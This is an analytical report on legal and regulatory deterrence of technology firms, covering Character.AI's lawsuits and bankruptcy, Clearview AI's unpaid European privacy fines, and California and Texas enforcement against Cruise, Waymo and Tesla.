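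The company faced government pressure as well as lawsuits. Texas had opened an investigation in August, the FTC was studying chatbots' effects on children, and California's governor had signed a law on companion chatbots 16 days before the announcement. Fortune (2025) reported that the company attributed the ban at least partly to questions from regulators. That explanation may be sincere, but a company fighting several families in court also has good reason not to credit their lawsuits. A letter from 42 attorneys general to more than a dozen technology companies came in December, too late to have contributed to the ban.

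The company acted on at least one private letter without being sued. Disney demanded that it remove Disney characters, and by October 1, 2025 the company said it had done so. Disney had well-established intellectual property rights and could easily afford to sue. The service also had more than 100 million characters, so removing Disney's was a relatively small loss.

It is less clear how well the ban worked. In December 2025, after the deadline, the television programme *60 Minutes* reported that researchers had logged in with a false age. Kentucky makes a similar allegation, and also alleges that a newer feature called Stories still showed minors romantic and violent scenes. As with Grok, such tests show that a safeguard can fail, but not how often.

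### What the Florida court decided

In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let most of Garcia's claims proceed, according to Bloomberg Law's *Google, Chatbot Maker to Face Bulk of Suit Over Teen Suicide* (2025). At this stage a judge assumes the plaintiff's allegations are true and decides whether they would support a legal claim, so the judge didn't decide whether a chatbot had caused Setzer's death.

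The judge treated the app as a product for claims about its design, so its maker could be liable for design defects. Garcia could sue over missing age checks, for example, but could not claim that the ideas in a conversation were defective. The judge also declined to hold "at this stage" that the chatbot's output was speech, which the US Constitution protects.

The law professor Eric Goldman's *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* criticises both conclusions. He argues that strings of words are plainly speech, whoever the speaker is, and he is probably right. He also rejects the judge's distinction between an app's defects and its content, saying that nobody can discuss the defects without discussing the content. This is less convincing, because a missing age check is a fairly clear exception. Goldman further argues that the government can't require age checks online. About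 five weeks after the ruling, the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law requiring them on pornography sites, which weakens his argument but doesn't settle whether the government can require them for chatbots.

### How a private lawsuit deters

A company facing a lawsuit may fear the process as well as the damages. In discovery, the stage when each side must hand over relevant documents, plaintiffs can find out who received a warning and what they did about it. An ignored warning can become evidence that the company knew of the danger. In Garcia's case, the judge relied on allegations that Google's own employees had raised concerns about the technology. She held that these could support an inference that Google knew Character.AI was defective.

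In the basic version of Becker's model, a warning does the recipient no harm, but legal discovery of that warning makes a later penalty more likely or larger. Discovery also gives a company a perverse incentive to discourage employees from putting their concerns in writing. Goldman points out that Google may have dealt with the concerns before the product launched, a possibility the judge couldn't consider so early in the case.

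Insurers and investors can put pressure on a company before a trial. An insurer that expects claims may charge more, demand safeguards or refuse to cover the product, and investors may pay less for a company with large lawsuits pending. Character.AI explored a sale or new funding while facing two lawsuits and the Texas investigation, according to PYMNTS's *Character.AI Explores Sale or New Funding Amid Rising Costs*. High running costs would have worried investors too, so it's hard to say how much the lawsuits mattered.

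A ruling can also change what other companies expect. The Florida decision showed plaintiffs that such a case could survive an early challenge, although a preliminary ruling by a trial court doesn't bind other judges. The Tech Justice Law Project, which represented Garcia, went too far in saying the decision sent a "clear signal" that AI companies could not escape liability for real-world harm. Goldman predicted that more such cases would follow, and three more families sued Character.AI within four months.

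Private lawsuits can also alert the government. Several states began investigating Character.AI after Garcia sued, according to the notice from the attorneys general. Kentucky filed its own case in January 2026, which Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Hit With First State Kids’ Chatbot Harm Suit* (2026) describes as the first chatbot-harm case brought by a state. Alerting the government may be one of the most important effects of private lawsuits, because a state can seek changes to a product on behalf of everyone who uses it.

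The settlements limited what other companies could learn. Character.AI and Google agreed in principle to settle with several families, and the court filings contained no admission of liability. The terms were not disclosed, so rivals don't know what the cases cost, and no appeals court will use them to decide whether a chatbot is a product or whether its output is speech. Settling was understandable for the families, who would otherwise have faced years of litigation, but it did less to deter other companies.

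### Why the company ran out of money

When Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on October 12, 2026, it blamed "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds", according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* (2026). The operational problems alone may have been enough. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) gives figures that the news site 404 Media took from the chief executive's court declaration:

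| | Average or peak per month |
|---|---|
| Computing costs, 2024 | $13.8 million |
| Computing costs, 2025 | $10 million |
| Computing costs, January–August 2026 | $7 million |
| Salaries and benefits, January–August 2026 | $2.5 million |
| Highest revenue from all sources | $5.3 million |

Even in its best month, the company earned less than it spent on computing alone in 2026. By August it was losing $8–9 million a month. The lawsuits added legal costs and may have deterred investors who could have covered the losses, but other AI companies should be careful about concluding that litigation destroyed the business.

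The company had more than $50 million in debt, according to Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney*. In December it chose Smirks and Pangs Acquisition's bid of over $32 million for the platform and Disney's bid of $20 million for a licence and some other assets, according to Character.AI's *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). Only $24.7 million of the larger bid is cash, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). The two bids would therefore bring in at most about $45 million in cash, less than the company owed, and bankruptcy costs will reduce what creditors receive.

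### The first $30 million

The economist Steven Shavell explained in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986) why a company with few assets takes too little care. It can't lose more than it has, so any damages beyond that don't affect its decision. Let A be the company's assets, D the damages if the harm occurs, and c the cost of a safeguard that reduces the probability of harm from p₁ to p₂. A company that considers only its own money buys the safeguard if:

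(p₁ − p₂) × the smaller of A and D > c

Suppose a chatbot has a 10% chance of causing $300 million in harm, for which a court would hold its maker fully liable. A $5 million safeguard would cut the chance to 2%. Two companies with different assets would make different decisions:

| | Company with $30 million | Company with $300 million |
|---|---|---|
| Expected loss without the safeguard | $3 million | $30 million |
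| Expected loss with the safeguard | $0.6 million | $6 million |
| Saving from the safeguard | $2.4 million | $24 million |
| Cost of the safeguard | $5 million | $5 million |
| Decision | Doesn't buy it | Buys it |

The safeguard would prevent $24 million of expected harm for $5 million, but the smaller company would save only $2.4 million by buying it. Doubling the damages to $600 million wouldn't change its decision. The company would need at least $62.5 million at stake for the safeguard to pay for itself. For the same reason, a poor company may launch a product that it would abandon if it had to pay for all the harm.

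Start-ups often fit this description, because they spend investors' money quickly and own little that a court could seize. But their owners may have more to lose than the company's cash. Investors valued Character.AI at $1 billion in 2023, and a disastrous lawsuit could have wiped out much of that value. This may help explain why the company gave up open-ended chat with minors despite its weak finances. As it approached bankruptcy, its owners had less value left to protect, so another large claim would have deterred it much less.

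Owners can also take money out of a company before anyone sues it. In August 2024, less than three months before Garcia sued, Google rehired both of Character.AI's founders and licensed some of the company's technology in a deal worth $2.7 billion. Any of that money paid to founders or investors was no longer available to the company for damages. Courts can sometimes recover such payments, but a later lawsuit is not sufficient grounds by itself.

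### Insurance and the liability of backers

A company with $30 million has little reason to voluntarily buy insurance for the full $300 million, because most of the coverage would protect the people the company might harm. Without the safeguard, a fair premium would be $30 million, but the company's expected loss is only $3 million.

A government could make the insurance compulsory. If the insurer could verify the safeguard, it would cut the premium from $30 million to $6 million, and the company would spend $5 million on the safeguard to save $24 million. But the required cover would have to be large enough. With only $20 million of cover, the $5 million safeguard would save the company just $4 million ($1.6 million in premiums and $2.4 million of its own expected loss), so the company wouldn't buy it.

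If the insurer couldn't verify the safeguard, compulsory insurance could make the company less likely to adopt it. The premium would be the same with or without it, and the company would lose even the small incentive that comes from having its own $30 million at risk. This is a serious problem for companion chatbots because insurers have few past claims to learn from and the product can change every few weeks. Compulsory insurance would still compensate victims, and it would also encourage safeguards if insurers could test products themselves.

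Making backers liable would put more money at stake without relying on an insurer, but it is hard to decide which backers should be liable. A fund with small stakes in fifty start-ups can't supervise each one closely, and if it were liable for all of them, it might stop investing in useful products as well as dangerous ones. Google is a better candidate. Garcia alleged that it had helped develop the technology, supplied computing services and known about the risks. The judge let her pursue claims that Google was liable as the maker of a component and for assisting Character.AI's wrongdoing.

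Goldman warns that the component argument could make any developer liable for what others build with its model, so developers might stop offering models to outside companies. That would strengthen the largest AI companies. Courts could reduce this risk by limiting liability to backers that knew of a specific danger and had enough control to address it. Kentucky has also sued both founders personally, which could deter people who expect to leave before their company fails.

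Courts and regulators can also issue orders that a company can follow regardless of its wealth. For example, a company that can't pay $300 million can still turn off a feature. Kentucky is asking for such an order, as well as up to $2,000 for each wilful violation. At $2,000 each, 15,000 violations would use up all the assets of the company in the example.

### A new owner and old promises

The bankruptcy could undo some of what the lawsuits achieved. The company is seeking to sell its assets free of earlier claims, according to Character.AI's *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026), so the buyer would get the product without the pressure that led the old owner to change it. Such a sale isn't necessarily bad for creditors, because a buyer would pay less if it also took on the lawsuits.

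The attorneys general told the bankruptcy court that the limit on minors' chats "is voluntary and could be rolled back at any time, including by a purchaser". They want any buyer to use age checks that don't rely only on a typed birth date, to restrict minors' open-ended chats, and to remove characters that pose as doctors or therapists. They negotiated with the company over such problems before the bankruptcy but did not reach an agreement.

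Smirks and Pangs' first contract, signed in November for $10 million, didn't commit the buyer to any safety or privacy rules after the sale, according to *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent* (Rijo, 2026). The contract also required a court order clearing the buyer of liability for earlier conversations. Character.AI now says the buyer is committed to its safety standards and won't receive the accounts of under-18s. But Character.AI can withhold only the accounts it has identified as belonging to minors, and the attorneys general think it has probably misclassified many other minors as adults. The court is due to consider the sale on December 7 and 8.

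### Replika and the new laws

Replika's experience in Italy also suggests that an order can change a company's behavior before any fine. Its owner, Luka, added age checks after the authority's order of February 2023. In April 2025, the authority fined Luka €5 million and found that the checks still had faults. The fine can't have caused Luka to add the checks, though the prospect of one may have contributed.

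There is less evidence that Character.AI's troubles changed how its competitors behave. When it banned open-ended chat for minors, it said it was going further than they had, so a year of lawsuits against it had apparently not persuaded them to do the same. Nolan reports that OpenAI, which faces similar lawsuits over ChatGPT, denied responsibility for the death of 16-year-old Adam Raine but said it was working with mental health professionals to strengthen its protections.

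New laws in New York and California impose some duties on every company that runs a companion chatbot. New York's, which took effect in November 2025, requires companies to respond to signs of suicidal thoughts and to remind users regularly that they aren't talking to a person. The state can seek up to $15,000 a day for violations. Over a year that comes to about $5.5 million, roughly what Character.AI earned in its best month.

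California's law, in force since January 2026, also requires companies to have a plan for dealing with users' suicidal thoughts. At least every three hours, companies must remind users they know to be minors to take a break. They must also take steps to keep sexually explicit images from these users. People harmed by a violation can sue for their losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. The law gives families a clearer duty to base a claim on than Garcia had, although a judgment-proof company still might not pay them.

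These duties would bind Character.AI's buyer even if the bankruptcy court added no conditions. But neither law requires a company to keep minors out of open-ended chat, so the next owner could let them back in, reversing the most important change Character.AI made during the lawsuits.

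## Clearview AI: large fines that regulators could not collect

Authorities in four EU countries have fined Clearview AI, an American company, a total of €95.7 million for copying photographs of people's faces from the web. It had paid none of that by October 2025, according to the security news site CyberInsider, and nobody seems to have reported a payment since. Like Character.AI, Clearview could not have paid a very large award, but European regulators have a more basic problem: they have little to seize, because the company has no office in the EU and says it has no customers there.

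### A search engine for faces

Clearview's software copies photographs of faces from web pages that don't require a login. For each face, it calculates a template, a set of numbers describing the face's geometry. A police officer can upload a picture of an unknown suspect, and the software finds the photographs with the most similar templates and gives the address of each page where they appeared. Those pages may reveal the person's name, job and friends.

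Each EU country's data protection authority enforces the GDPR, the EU's privacy law. In *Restricted Committee Deliberation No. SAN-2022-019 of 17 October 2022 concerning CLEARVIEW AI* (2022), France's authority, the CNIL, found that Clearview had collected more than 20 billion images worldwide, of children as well as adults.

Under the GDPR, a company needs a legal basis, such as consent, to process personal data. Clearview hadn't asked for consent, and Italy's authority decided that its "legitimate interest" was not a valid basis either, according to the EDPB's *Facial recognition* (2022). The authority also found that Clearview hadn't properly informed people or answered their requests for their data on time.

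### Six penalties

The European authorities imposed these penalties:

| Country | Decision | Penalty | Other orders | Clearview's response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italy | February 10, 2022 | €20 million | Stop collecting, delete the data, appoint an EU representative | Didn't appeal |
| Britain | May 2022 | £7.5 million | Stop collecting, delete the data | Appealed |
| Greece | July 2022 | €20 million | Stop collecting, delete the data | Didn't appeal |
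| France | October 17, 2022 | €20 million | Stop collecting without a legal basis, delete the data | Sent no proof of compliance |
| France | April 13, 2023 | €5.2 million | None | Didn't appeal |
| Netherlands | May 16, 2024 | €30.5 million | Stop the violations or pay up to €5.1 million more | Didn't object |

Austria's authority also found that Clearview had acted illegally, according to noyb, an Austrian privacy group that had complained about the company in 2021.

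The French authority, CNIL, tried most of the lower levels of an enforcement pyramid before fining Clearview. It sent the company a questionnaire in October 2020 and got a reply within a month. In November 2021 CNIL ordered Clearview to comply with the GDPR within two months. Clearview didn't answer the order or two reminders. It sent no written defence, and nobody represented it at the hearing in October 2022. CNIL then imposed the €20 million fine and gave the company another two months to comply, with a penalty of €100,000 for each day after that, according to IAPP's *CNIL orders additional 5.2M euro fine against Clearview AI*.

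The €5.2 million that followed equals 52 days of delay. EDPB's *Facial recognition* (2023) attributes the penalty to Clearview's failure to send proof that it had obeyed the order, so paying the first fine would not have been enough to avoid it. A news report, SecurityWeek's *France Punishes Clearview AI For Failing To Pay Fine*, instead described the penalty as a punishment for not paying.

Meanwhile the database grew from about 3 billion images in early 2020 to 10 billion in October 2021, and by October 2025 Clearview claimed more than 60 billion. These are worldwide figures, so they don't show how many new photographs came from Europe. But the Dutch authority also thought the earlier penalties had not changed the company's practices, according to SiliconANGLE (2024).

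### Imposing a fine and collecting it

A regulator can fine a company anywhere in the world if the law covers what the company did. Unless the company pays voluntarily, the regulator needs something to seize, such as a bank account, an office or money that customers owe the company. Clearview said in 2021 that it had never had a contract with an EU customer, according to IAPP's *EU advocacy groups file claims against Clearview AI*. A European regulator could ask an American court for help, but American courts generally don't enforce other countries' fines.

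Clearview's absence from Europe also meant that regulators acted separately. Normally, the authority in the country where a company has its main European office leads the case. Clearview had no such office, so CNIL concluded that each authority had to act alone in its own territory. The separate cases led to several fines, but no authority had a better way to collect than the others.

Becker's model has one probability, of conviction, but here it helps to add a second. Let p be the chance that a regulator imposes a fine, q the chance that it collects, and f the fine:

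Expected cost = p × q × f

Suppose a regulator is certain to impose a €20 million fine but has a 1% chance of collecting it. The expected cost to the company is €200,000. An extra penalty of €5.2 million, like the French one, adds €52,000. The regulator would have to impose a €2 billion fine to match the expected cost of a €20 million fine it was sure to collect.

Even larger fines wouldn't work, because Clearview would be judgment-proof, meaning unable to pay them. The company was worth about $225 million in January 2024, so with a 1% chance of collection, the largest possible fine would have an expected cost of about $2.25 million. With no chance of collection, the expected cost would be zero regardless of the size of the fine.

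The EU penalties total nearly half of Clearview's estimated value, a far larger share than the repeat offenders in Lund and Sarin's study paid. Clearview probably couldn't have paid in full, but a regulator able to collect could have seriously threatened it with bankruptcy.

Clearview's response to the €30.5 million Dutch fine suggests that it didn't expect to pay. It called the decision "unlawful, devoid of due process" and "unenforceable", according to Tech Monitor. It also lost the right to appeal because it didn't object to the fine, as Privacy Laws & Business' *Netherlands’ DPA fines Clearview AI €30.5 million* reports. If Clearview had thought it might have to pay, it would probably have kept that right.

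Clearview's case holds only limited lessons for the largest AI developers because they have offices and paying customers in Europe. But a small developer that can do without Europe may learn from it that it can ignore European regulators too.

### Whose law applies

Clearview's main defence is that European privacy law doesn't apply to it. The GDPR covers a company outside the EU if its processing is "related to" monitoring the behaviour of people in the EU. Britain kept the same rule when it left. Clearview says it only matches faces, and that any monitoring is done by its customers, which are foreign governments the law doesn't cover.

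The first part of this argument is reasonable up to a point. CNIL's decision quotes official guidance that collecting personal data online doesn't automatically count as monitoring, and an officer who searches once for a suspect's name isn't obviously monitoring anybody. But CNIL replied that the results form a profile of a person's life, and that repeated searches show how that profile changes. The law also requires only a connection with monitoring, and a tool that police use to investigate people meets that requirement fairly easily.

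A British tribunal accepted the second part in October 2023. It held that the regulator, the Information Commissioner, had no power to fine Clearview, because the GDPR doesn't apply to the activities of foreign governments (Slaughter and May, a law firm, explains the reasoning). A higher tribunal reversed that decision in October 2025, according to ICO's *UK Upper Tribunal hands down judgment on Clearview AI Inc* (2025). In December the higher tribunal gave Clearview permission to appeal.

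The Court of Appeal heard the case from October 19 to 21, 2026, and had apparently not ruled by early December. Privacy International, a campaign group supporting the regulator, replied that only governments can claim immunity, so a private company can't rely on its customers' immunity (Rijo, 2026, *Clearview AI faces Court of Appeal test of 7.5m pound UK fine*). This seems the better view, particularly for the years when private companies also used the database. But Clearview has a point that, without immunity, an American company serving American police could have to follow the privacy law of every country whose residents appear in its photographs.

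If Clearview loses, the case goes back to the first tribunal, which still has to decide whether the £7.5 million fine was justified. The company argues that, apart from the fine, an order to delete data could end its business, according to Burt (2026) in *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring*.

In Britain, Clearview has argued that the regulator lacks jurisdiction and sought a ruling, as a company that sincerely disagreed would. It could have taken the same argument to court in the EU but didn't. Its objection may be sincere, but the difference suggests that it saw little danger in ignoring the EU authorities.

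### What courts in Illinois could do

Since 2008, Illinois has required companies to get written consent before collecting biometric data, such as face templates. People can sue for $1,000 for a negligent violation or $5,000 for a reckless or intentional one. At the higher rate, awards to 45,000 people would equal Clearview's estimated value.

The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) sued in May 2020, and a state court approved a settlement in May 2022, the same month as the British fine. According to ACLU's *In Big Win, Settlement Ensures Clearview AI Complies With Groundbreaking Illinois Biometric*, Clearview accepted:

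- a permanent nationwide ban on giving most private companies and individuals access to the database
- a five-year ban on giving access to state and local agencies in Illinois, including the police
- a form that lets Illinois residents block their faces from search results
- an end to free trials for individual police officers without their employers' approval.

Clearview had already cut off private clients in 2020, according to a news report republished by techyes, and the settlement made that change permanent. The first lawsuits came in January 2020, days after a New York Times exposé, so the lawsuits, the publicity or both might have prompted the change. The settlement didn't require Clearview to stop collecting photographs or delete its database, and Clearview could still sell to federal agencies and to police outside Illinois.

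Even so, Clearview has followed American privacy laws that it could have resisted. *In re Clearview AI, Inc. Consumer Privacy Litigation* (Hamilton, 2026), a federal appeals court opinion, notes that the company extended its opt-out programme to other states, or left them, when new laws required it. The most likely reason is that American courts could punish it for disobedience. Cost is a less likely explanation, even though opt-outs are cheap because few people use them and deleting everyone's data by default would be expensive. The French order also required Clearview to respond to individual requests for access and deletion, which should have been similarly cheap, and Clearview offered no proof that it had done so.

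Getting money from Clearview has been hard even in the United States. Negotiations in a separate class action failed in 2022 because the company couldn't afford a large payment, and the retired judge who mediated said it couldn't pay a judgment even "in the tens" of millions of dollars. The two sides eventually agreed that the people in the database would receive the value of a 23% stake in the company, worth about $52 million in January 2024. A court-appointed official could instead demand 17% of Clearview's revenue since the settlement's approval.

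A district judge approved the deal in March 2025, but the appeals court threw it out on July 13, 2026. Some class members would have received ten times as much as others, and nobody had separately represented those due to receive the least. The parties must now negotiate again or continue the case.

A stake in Clearview is a clever way to get something from a company with little cash, and it costs the founders more if the company succeeds. But it wouldn't give them much reason to change their conduct, because they would still profit from each new customer, and so would the people whose faces Clearview had copied. Two class members objected for that reason. The court replied that a stake was acceptable when the alternative was probably bankruptcy.

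### Directors who travel

Regulators who can't collect a fine from a company may be able to fine its directors. The Dutch authority said in 2024 that it would investigate whether it could do this with Clearview. The authority's chairman, Aleid Wolfsen, said directors are liable if they know about a violation, have the authority to stop it, and consciously let it continue. A director who has received several official decisions can't easily claim not to have known about the violation.

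In October 2025 noyb filed a criminal complaint with Austrian prosecutors against Clearview and its managers. Some GDPR violations are crimes in Austria, so a conviction could lead to prison, and prosecutors can use EU-wide criminal procedures. The headline of PPC Land's *Criminal charges filed against Clearview AI after regulatory fines fail* overstates this step, since only prosecutors can decide to bring charges. Neither the prosecutors nor the Dutch authority seems to have announced any action against a manager by early December 2026.

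Personal liability would be useful against Clearview mainly because managers travel. A manager might ignore a fine that nobody can collect, but would probably hesitate to visit Italy if there were a warrant for their arrest there.

The threat of personal liability is still fairly weak against executives who are content to stay in the United States. Extradition normally requires the conduct to be a crime in both countries, and American police forces are Clearview's customers. Personal liability should work better on executives with family, property or other business in Europe. It could also make recruitment harder, though it might scare away innocent employees too if prosecutors didn't limit cases to people with the power to stop the violation.

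### Customers, investors and suppliers

Regulators can avoid the collection problem by sanctioning Clearview's local customers instead. The Dutch authority warned organisations in the Netherlands that using Clearview would be illegal and could bring "hefty fines". A Dutch police force can't ignore its own country's regulator, so this threat should keep Clearview out of the Dutch market. But it doesn't stop American police from searching for Dutch faces, and European regulators can't fine the American government. US Immigration and Customs Enforcement is a Clearview customer, according to Cushing and Masnick.

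American plaintiffs have tried a similar approach with private customers. They sued the department store chain Macy's along with Clearview, and wanted Macy's to represent other businesses that had used the database. Large retailers can pay damages that a start-up can't, so they have good reason to check whether a supplier is breaking the law.

Investors may matter more for a young company that depends on outside money. The judge in the class action *In re Clearview AI, Inc., Consumer Privacy Litigation*, in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois, wrote that investment and government contracts "had dried up during the litigation". This is some evidence that lawsuits can restrict a company's funding before anyone wins. But Clearview survived, and bad publicity may have driven investors away as well. European regulators would have the most influence over investors that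 do business in Europe.

The same is true of suppliers such as cloud providers and banks, if the law lets regulators act against them. Social networks and other websites also supply Clearview's photographs, though unwillingly. CNIL found that Clearview collected what anyone could see without an account, so these sites could show pictures of people only to logged-in users. That would make new photographs harder to collect, but it would also hide them from visitors without accounts and wouldn't remove the billions that Clearview already has.

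## Driverless cars: recalls, repeated reports and suspended permits

A driverless-car company in California can't ignore its regulator the way Clearview ignored regulators in Europe, because it needs permits from the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV). The DMV suspended Cruise's permits in 2023 and barred Waymo from freeways in 2026, and both companies stopped more of their operations than the DMV had ordered. In Texas, where the state had not yet started enforcing a permit system, Waymo kept its cars running after a school district demanded a pause.

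### Cruise: $2 million in fines and a lost business

On October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors (GM). The Cruise car hit her, stopped, and then tried to pull over with her underneath. It dragged her 20 feet, according to Silicon Republic's *California suspends Cruise’s robotaxi permit over safety risks* (2023).

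Cruise met the DMV the next day. By the DMV's account, the company showed officials a video that ended when the car first stopped, and they learned of the dragging from another agency. Cruise said it had shown them everything. A law firm hired by Cruise later found that employees had tried to play the full video over a poor internet connection and had not pointed out the dragging. The company may not have planned to deceive anyone, but its employees knew about the dragging, which was the most important fact about the collision.

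On October 24, the California DMV suspended Cruise's permits to test driverless cars and to offer them to the public. The suspension took effect immediately and had no end date, according to *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023). KQED reported that the DMV cited both safety and the missing details as reasons. Cruise could still test cars with a safety driver, and the DMV told it how to get the permits back, according to Motor Authority. Within days, Cruise stopped its driverless service across the United States.

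The fines came much later:

| Authority | Date | Penalty | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| California Public Utilities Commission | June 2024 | $112,500 | Withholding information about the collision |
| National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) | September 2024 | $1.5 million | Incomplete crash reports |
| US Justice Department | November 2024 | $500,000 | A false report to NHTSA |

All three fines, about $2.1 million in total, were for what Cruise had told regulators, not for the collision itself. Cruise had lost more than $700 million in the three months before the collision, so the fines equalled about seven hours of losses at that rate.

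The suspension did far more damage than the fines. Cruise's chief executive resigned in November 2023, and the company cut about a quarter of its staff in December. A year later GM stopped funding the robotaxi business, on which it had spent more than $10 billion. GM cited growing competition and the time and money needed to expand, so the suspension wasn't the only cause. But if even 1% of that $10 billion was lost because of the suspension, the loss was almost fifty times as large as the fines.

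A sanction this severe can also tempt a company to hide a crash. If employees think the company will lose its permit if they report honestly, they may risk submitting an incomplete report. Regulators can reduce the temptation by getting evidence from other sources, as the DMV did here, and by treating companies that fully report crashes much better than those that don't.

### Waymo and the school buses

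Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, runs driverless taxis in Austin, Texas. Drivers there must stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. In September 2025 a Waymo car in Atlanta drove around a stopped bus. Publicity about that incident led the Austin school district to review video from its own buses, and it found more cases, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times*. The district's bus drivers had not reported any of them.

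| Date | Public bodies | Waymo |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | NHTSA opens an investigation on October 17 | Finds a software fault |
| November 5–17 | | Updates its cars, and assures the district that a fix is in place |
| November 20 | The district counts 19 violations and demands a pause at school hours | Declines |
| November 24 | NHTSA asks whether Waymo has paused and plans a recall | |
| December 10 | | Files a recall covering 3,067 cars |
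| January 2026 | The district's count reaches 24; a second federal investigation opens | |
| March 25 | Another violation in Austin | |
| November 6 | NHTSA begins to examine whether the recall worked | Says it has had no citations since March |

Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes the fault. Waymo designed its cars not to obstruct buses. A software release in August 2025 changed how the cars predicted other vehicles' movements. After that, a car that had correctly stopped for a school bus might calculate that it was in the bus's way and drive on.

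Five of the 19 violations came after Waymo's assurance of November 5, according to Austin ISD's *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066* (2025). Some of those five may have involved cars still waiting for the update. In one of the five, a car passed a bus while a student was still in the road. The district wanted Waymo to keep its cars off the streets from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. until it could guarantee that they would obey the law.

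Waymo replied that its fixes were sufficient and that its cars now did better around school buses than human drivers, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). It had some reason to object to a pause, which would have put passengers into cars driven by people. Human drivers illegally pass Austin's school buses more than 7,000 times a year, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*. But Austin has far more human drivers than Waymo cars, so the totals don't show which are safer.

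Human drivers seem to have responded to the district's cameras. The district saw 10,000 to 12,000 illegal passes a year before it fitted them and began issuing citations in 2024. Its transport director said repeat offending had since fallen. A citation is a much weaker threat to Waymo, which can easily pay it, but one software update can improve every Waymo car at once.

The recall changed nothing on the road, because Waymo owned all the cars and had finished updating them three weeks earlier. NHTSA had asked Waymo by e-mail whether it would file a recall (Topka, 2025, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*), and Waymo's safety board decided to do so eight days later. Filing still mattered, because it committed Waymo to a stated remedy that NHTSA could later check.

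### A warning ignored or a fix that failed

Waymo acted on the warning about its software but rejected the request to pause. Its engineers had found the fault before the district's letter. In early December, Waymo sent two cars to a four-hour test with seven of the district's buses. After the test, the district recorded another two or three violations.

At least one later case had a different cause and could have happened even if the November update had worked perfectly. On January 12, 2026, a Waymo car stopped for a school bus in Austin and asked a remote worker in Michigan whether the bus had its signals on, according to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). The worker wrongly answered no, and the car drove past. Five human drivers also passed the bus.

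In November 2026 NHTSA said that most of the incidents it had identified came after the fix, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). The period after the fix was also much longer, so it could contain most of the incidents even if they had become less frequent. Suppose there were 20 incidents in the eight weeks before Waymo finished the update and 30 in the fifty weeks after it. Then 60% would have come after the fix, even though the weekly rate would have fallen by about three quarters, from 2.5 to 0.6.

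Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) points out that the real total of incidents isn't public. Austin's school district counted about 1.5 violations a week up to November 20, then five in the eight weeks to mid-January, which suggests some improvement. But schools were closed for part of those eight weeks, so the improvement was smaller than it looks. Waymo's clean record since March also includes the summer holidays. It covers only citations, so it could miss passes like the first one Waymo traced to the fault, which didn't lead to a citation.

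Judging whether Waymo's fix worked requires knowing how often its cars met a stopped school bus, and that number is missing. NHTSA asked for it in *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), along with the cause of each incident and the software version. The fix failed if the share of encounters ending in an illegal pass hardly changed after November 17. If that share fell sharply and the remaining passes had other causes, the fix worked but was too narrow.

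Neither result would show whether Waymo was right to refuse the pause. Judging that requires the tests and risk estimates Waymo had on November 20. If they showed that many illegal passes would continue, Waymo knowingly left schoolchildren at risk. From the public evidence, it seems more likely that Waymo trusted an incomplete fix too much.

A second federal agency, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), is still investigating. It has no enforcement power, though companies usually adopt its recommendations, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Probed by US Safety Agency Over Austin School Bus Mishaps* (2026). Koopman, in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, expected the agency's final report to take 12 to 24 months. Meanwhile, Waymo expanded its service to Houston, Dallas and San Antonio in February 2026, according to Bloomberg's *Waymo to Debut in Biggest Texas Cities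 After New York Setback* (2026).

Texas had a law on driverless permits when the dispute began, but the state didn't start enforcing it until late May 2026, six months after the district's letter. The state's motor vehicle department can now restrict or revoke a company's authorisation, according to TxDMV's *Automated Vehicles Regulatory Program*. The Dallas Express reports that the department is unlikely to act unless a vehicle's conduct could cause serious injury or death. Driving past a bus while a child is in the road would seem to meet that threshold.

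### The same company on California's freeways

Waymo responded very differently when a regulator could restrict its permit. On May 18, 2026, its cars drove into freeway construction zones in California. Waymo stopped using freeways and filed another recall, then began returning to them in July (Holt, 2026, *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again*). On November 5, three of its cars entered a closed construction area on a freeway south of San Francisco. The next day, another Waymo tried to get past police cars that were slowing traffic.

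California's DMV barred Waymo from the state's freeways on November 11, citing repeated incursions despite earlier restrictions and corrective measures, according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026). Nobody had been hurt. Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026) reports that Waymo then also left freeways in its other markets, saying it wanted to evaluate its performance.

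Both disputes involved a fault that seemed to return after a fix, but the body making the demand in Austin had no power to stop the cars. The comparison is imperfect because freeway rides were a newer part of Waymo's business, so giving them up probably cost less than stopping in Austin for eight hours every school day. Waymo had also paused freeway driving in May, and may have been more worried about crashes at high speed. Still, the DMV could require a pause without persuading Waymo that it was reasonable.

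### Tesla changes a name

California also acted against Tesla's licences over its advertising. Tesla sold driver-assistance features as "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability", although its cars needed a driver's supervision. The DMV says it filed accusations against Tesla's manufacturing and dealer licences in November 2023. Tesla later renamed "Full Self-Driving Capability" to "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)" but kept "Autopilot".

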